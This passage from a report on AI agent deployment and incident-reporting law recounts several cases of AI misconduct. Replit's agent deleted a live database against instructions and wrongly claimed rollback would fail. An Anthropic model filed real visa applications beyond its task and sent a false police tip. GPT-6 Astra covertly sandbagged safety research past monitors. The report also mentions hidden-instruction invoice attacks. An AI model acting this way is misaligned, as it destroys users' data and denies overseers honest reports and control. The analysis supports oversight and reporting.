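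Fraud needs a separate calculation, because a dishonest supplier who finds a trick that works will use it again. The worst loss depends on the daily limit and on how quickly someone notices. At stage 3 it is $20,000 if staff reconcile the accounts every day and $100,000 if they do it every five working days, so reconciling more often improves safety more here than a slightly better model does. The planted fakes should include hidden instructions, altered bank details and near-duplicates. Catching all 300 would put the miss rate for fakes of those kinds below about 1%.

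The company also tests the approver, because otherwise stage 2 might add nothing. If the approver misses more than three of the 30 planted errors, the company should change the approver's job before relying on it, perhaps by showing the approver fewer payments and marking the suspicious details.

A new model version goes back to stage 1, but it can run in shadow while the old version keeps paying the invoices. The new version reads the same live invoices, and the payment system returns its usual confirmation without sending any money, so the model has few clues that this is a trial. The new version then handles 5% of the small payments before it gets the rest.

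When the agent is unsure, it should leave the invoice unpaid and ask, since paying a day late rarely costs much. Stopping halfway is more dangerous. If the connection drops just after the agent sends a payment, it must find out whether the bank received it before trying again. An agent that retries without checking could pay twice. The Cruise car made the same kind of mistake when it moved off without establishing where the woman was.

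After a serious error, the agent drops back a stage on the same day. Before it can return, the company has to find the cause and then run the corrected agent on at least 300 different invoices of the kind that went wrong, with no errors. Someone other than the agent's supplier should choose the invoices and count the results.

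## What should be reported when an AI agent causes harm?

If an agent pays a fraudster, the business running it can find the cause and restrict what the agent may do. Other businesses using the same model may have the same weakness, but usually no law requires anyone to warn them. New laws on AI incidents mainly cover disasters, and in the United States they apply only to companies that train the largest models.

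### The reporting laws

California and New York have passed reporting laws for *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, and for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice gives the details of the duties for those models. The main bill before the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act.

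| Rules | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the report | Penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm; stolen model weights or loss of control, if someone is hurt or killed; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office, which may share it within government | Up to $1 million, for large developers that mislead about catastrophic risk |
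| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Largely as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market regulators | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for misleading answers to regulators |
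| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious security breaches such as stolen weights | 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, for misleading answers to the Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (not law) | Frontier developers | As in California, but without the condition that someone is hurt | 72 hours; 24 hours to the police if life is in imminent danger | The Commerce Department and state attorneys general who opt in | None specific to incident reports |

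New York narrowed its frontier AI law before it took effect. The version that passed the legislature in 2025 would have covered a model acting without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments she signed on 27 March brought the law into line with California's.

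In Europe, Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules take effect, Article 73 has little to apply to. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies for breaking them.

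The FRONTIER Act has been with House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Targeted News Service reports that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The details in the table may therefore change.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count any "loss of control", a term it doesn't define, whereas California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds major property damage, which isn't in the statute.)

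The rules against lying may not cover every report of harm caused by an AI agent. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements covers the reports a company publishes when it releases a model, but not its incident reports. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. A false account of how an agent deleted a customer's files might break neither rule. A company that knowingly lied to the Commerce Department could still face prosecution under general criminal law, as Cruise did over its crash report.

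California's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires very little detail. A report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could comply in one paragraph without naming the model version.

### Most failures fall below the threshold

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Deleted data, a wrong payment or a break-in to another company's system would rarely come close to either threshold. If a shared fault made an agent lose $20,000 for each of 10,000 customers, the total would be $200 million, a fifth of the damage threshold, even if regulators treated all the losses as one incident.

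Two recent Anthropic incidents show how much this leaves out. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, but the department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July.

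Nobody was hurt in either case, so neither looks reportable under SB 53. Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications. The White House's new AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. In October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that covers this kind of failure much better than the state laws do.

The guidance defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if the event affects nobody outside the developer. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

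However, the guidance excludes incidents caused primarily by an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in an invoice. It would be better to report these incidents too and record the cause later, because the victim loses the same amount of money either way and the company may not know the cause for days. The distinction is still useful for engineers, who would fix the two problems differently.

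The AI Incident Reporting Act, a narrower proposal introduced in Congress in June, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS.

Voluntary databases collect many of the failures that these laws leave out. The non-profit AI Incident Database accepts public submissions, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news reports. Both are good for finding examples and spotting new kinds of failure, but they can't show how common a failure is, because most failures never reach the news and nobody counts the tasks that went well.

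The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. It uses the same vocabulary for small and large harms, and it covers near misses because it defines *hazards* as events that could plausibly have led to harm. But it doesn't require companies to report, and a journalist or victim who fills in the form usually can't see the agent's logs.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

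In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

The agent told Lemkin that it had run a database command after seeing empty query results, and that it had "panicked". It also told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

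The wrong answer about the rollback could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a customer who believed it might have given up on the data or built a new database over the old one.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was separating customers' development databases from their live ones, making backups easier to restore, and adding a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

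None of the laws in the table would clearly have required a report, even if all of them had been in force. Nobody was hurt, a coding tool isn't a high-risk system under the EU's rules, and the American reporting duties fall on the company that trained the model, while Replit built a product on top of one. Data protection law might have applied if the records included people in the EU, since it treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach.

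### What a full report would contain

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a template incident report with fields for the model's name and version, its level of autonomy, the tools it was connected to, known safeguards, who was affected and what may have contributed to the incident. A report about an agent needs a few more fields, mainly about what the agent changed. The table applies these to the Replit case, using what Lemkin and Masad posted at the time.

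| Field | What to record | The Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| State before | What data, money or systems the agent could affect, and which backups existed | A live database, with a rollback available |
| Instructions and permissions | What people told the agent, and what the software let it do | Lemkin had forbidden changes, but the agent could still make them |
| Versions | The model, the agent software, its tools and its standing instructions | Unclear from the posts |
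| Actions | Every command in order, with its time and result | One destructive command, by the agent's own account |
| Human approvals | Who approved what, and what they saw when they did | None, according to Lemkin |
| State after | What changed, what is recoverable and who checked | Data deleted, then restored by Lemkin |
| Logs | Where the original records are and who can alter them | Lemkin posted screenshots of the chat |
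| Other customers | Who else ran the same version with the same access | Probably many, since Replit changed the product for everyone |
| Corrections | What earlier accounts got wrong, and when someone noticed | The claim that a rollback would not work |

The second row is the most useful. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a conversation that nothing in the software enforced, so the agent could ignore or misread it. A report that recorded only the agent's disobedience might lead readers to retrain the model. If the report also listed the agent's permissions, they could see the cheaper and more reliable fix, which is to remove its access to live data.

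*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends recording how the agent got into each tool. It might have used the customer's password or the developer's, or created its own account. The difference matters because a customer can change their password but may not know about an account the agent created.

Agents that work in teams need longer records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on interviews and other input from 23 experts, adds to the record the agent's memory, its connections to other agents, the messages they exchanged and the intermediate states of any sub-agents. Without the messages, an investigator may blame an agent for deleting a file when another agent had wrongly told it the file was a copy. The paper also says no reporting standard exists yet for security incidents involving agents.

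### Why an agent's own account is not enough

When a language model explains an earlier action, it generates new text from whatever is in its context at that moment. It has no separate record of the computation that led to the action. If the software has trimmed the start of a long session to save space, the model may fill the gap with something plausible. If the model writes "I panicked," as a person might after a rash decision, an engineer learns nothing about why the command ran.

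Experiments support this doubt. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints to the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but even an honest explanation can be wrong about facts outside the conversation, such as whether a backup exists.

Logs record the command, the time and the database's response, regardless of what the agent later writes about them. They need to be stored where the agent can't edit them, since an agent with enough access to delete a database may also be able to delete the record of the deletion. The federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs partly for this reason. However, logs often don't show why the agent acted as it did.

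The agent's account still belongs in the report, labelled as a claim, because it can help investigators decide where to look first. Someone should check each of its statements against the logs or the affected system. In Lemkin's case, checking the most important statement meant trying the rollback.

### Developers, deployers and users

The facts about an incident are usually split between several parties. The developer knows the exact model version and can look for the same failure elsewhere. The *deployer*, the business that builds or runs the agent, knows what access the agent had and what people approved. The user knows what they asked for and often notices the damage first.

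What each party can see also depends on the product. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked in a browser run by OpenAI, so the company could obtain records of what happened there. If an agent works in the customer's own browser, the developer may have incomplete records of what happened.

If an unaffiliated company has modified a model, New York allows the developer's report to describe the limits of what the developer knows, according to the governor's memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That is fair to the developer, but someone who knows the rest should then have to report it. The EU's high-risk rules come closer to this, because they require a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider and the authorities.

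For agents, the deployer should file the first report, since it can see the damage and what permissions the agent had. The developer should then have perhaps ten days to add the model version and say whether other customers had the same problem. Both should have to preserve their logs as soon as either learns of the incident. Developers often delete business customers' records after about 30 days, so if an investigation is slow, the developer's records may be gone before investigators request them.

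Companies can take months to detect an incident. Anthropic didn't discover the false police tip until late September, about two months after its model sent it, and told the department in early October. California's 15 days and the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours both start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs could take months to notice one and still report on time. Reports should give the dates of both the event and its discovery, which would at least show which companies were slow to detect incidents.

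### Correcting an earlier report

First reports will often be wrong, because the deadlines are short and agents' failures can be hard to reconstruct. The FRONTIER Act would let a company amend its report "as necessary", but the July text sets no deadline for amendments. The EU's code of practice is stricter, calling for an update at least every four weeks while a serious incident remains unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

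A fixed schedule isn't enough if a company repeats its first account without checking it, as Cruise did in its ten-day update to NHTSA. A company should also have to correct a report whenever anyone responsible for it learns that it is materially wrong. It should have no more time to correct the report than it had to file it, and it should send the correction to everyone who received the original. If Replit had told customers that a deletion was permanent, a correction three weeks later would have been useless to most of them.

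### What OpenAI disclosed voluntarily

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI published "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", which reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed the behaviour, and the company hadn't found the exact cause. Although the disclosure was embarrassing for OpenAI, it was useful to other developers because they also use their models for safety research.

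It's doubtful that any law required OpenAI to report this. California's definition of a reportable incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hiding poor work from a supervisor might qualify as deception, but OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the model didn't subvert a control, or that the increase in catastrophic risk was too small. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words, and the EU's rules mostly require serious harm.

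Even if California had required a report, the public would probably have learned less from it than from OpenAI's post. The report would have been confidential, and the public might first have seen it mentioned in a line of an annual summary. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and a legal duty is mostly needed for companies that would rather publish nothing.

### Would a wider duty backfire?

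A candid report may record what engineers knew and which safeguard failed. Hoefer points out that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. The FRONTIER Act adds to the legal risk by letting state attorneys general both receive the reports and sue over breaches of the reporting rules, so company lawyers would treat each report as a document sent to a possible opponent in court.

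American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot files within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation, but not for a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI agents could bar plaintiffs from using a company's prompt report as proof of fault but still let them obtain the logs as evidence. The company would then gain little by writing a vague report.

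The same protection should cover honest errors that a company corrects promptly. It shouldn't cover deliberate lies or the underlying harm, because companies would then have reason to admit to problems without fixing them.

Employees also need protection, since they may know about an incident their managers have decided not to report. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique of the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill would let any member of the public report confidentially but would not protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53 does protect them, according to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill.

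If every blocked command counted as a near miss, regulators would receive too many reports. Suppose agents complete 10 million tasks a day and an automated check blocks a command in one task out of 1,000. That makes 10,000 reports a day, and reading them at 15 minutes each would take more than 300 people. Regulators would soon stop reading them, much as users stop reading permission requests when an agent makes too many.

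The deadline and level of detail for a report should therefore depend on what happened. A danger to life should be reported within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to a third party's system, the loss of live data, or a wrong payment above a set sum could be reported within 72 hours. Smaller failures and blocked actions could go into monthly totals, alongside the number of tasks of each kind, so that regulators can calculate rates. A near miss would need its own report only if the last safeguard caught it or if only luck prevented the harm. The agent's software can automatically identify most near misses caught by the last safeguard.

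Companies would also file fewer duplicate forms if governments accepted each other's. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California can accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York.

Some details are dangerous to publish, such as the exact wording that made an agent hand over passwords. A regulator can receive these in a confidential annex and withhold them until the affected companies have fixed the flaw, but it should publish the rest. From 2027 California will publish only anonymised and aggregated information. A business can't tell from a count of "loss of control" incidents whether its own agent has the same fault. It needs to know the product and version involved, what access the agent had and what went wrong. Waymo's competitors could find this kind of information in its recall filing.
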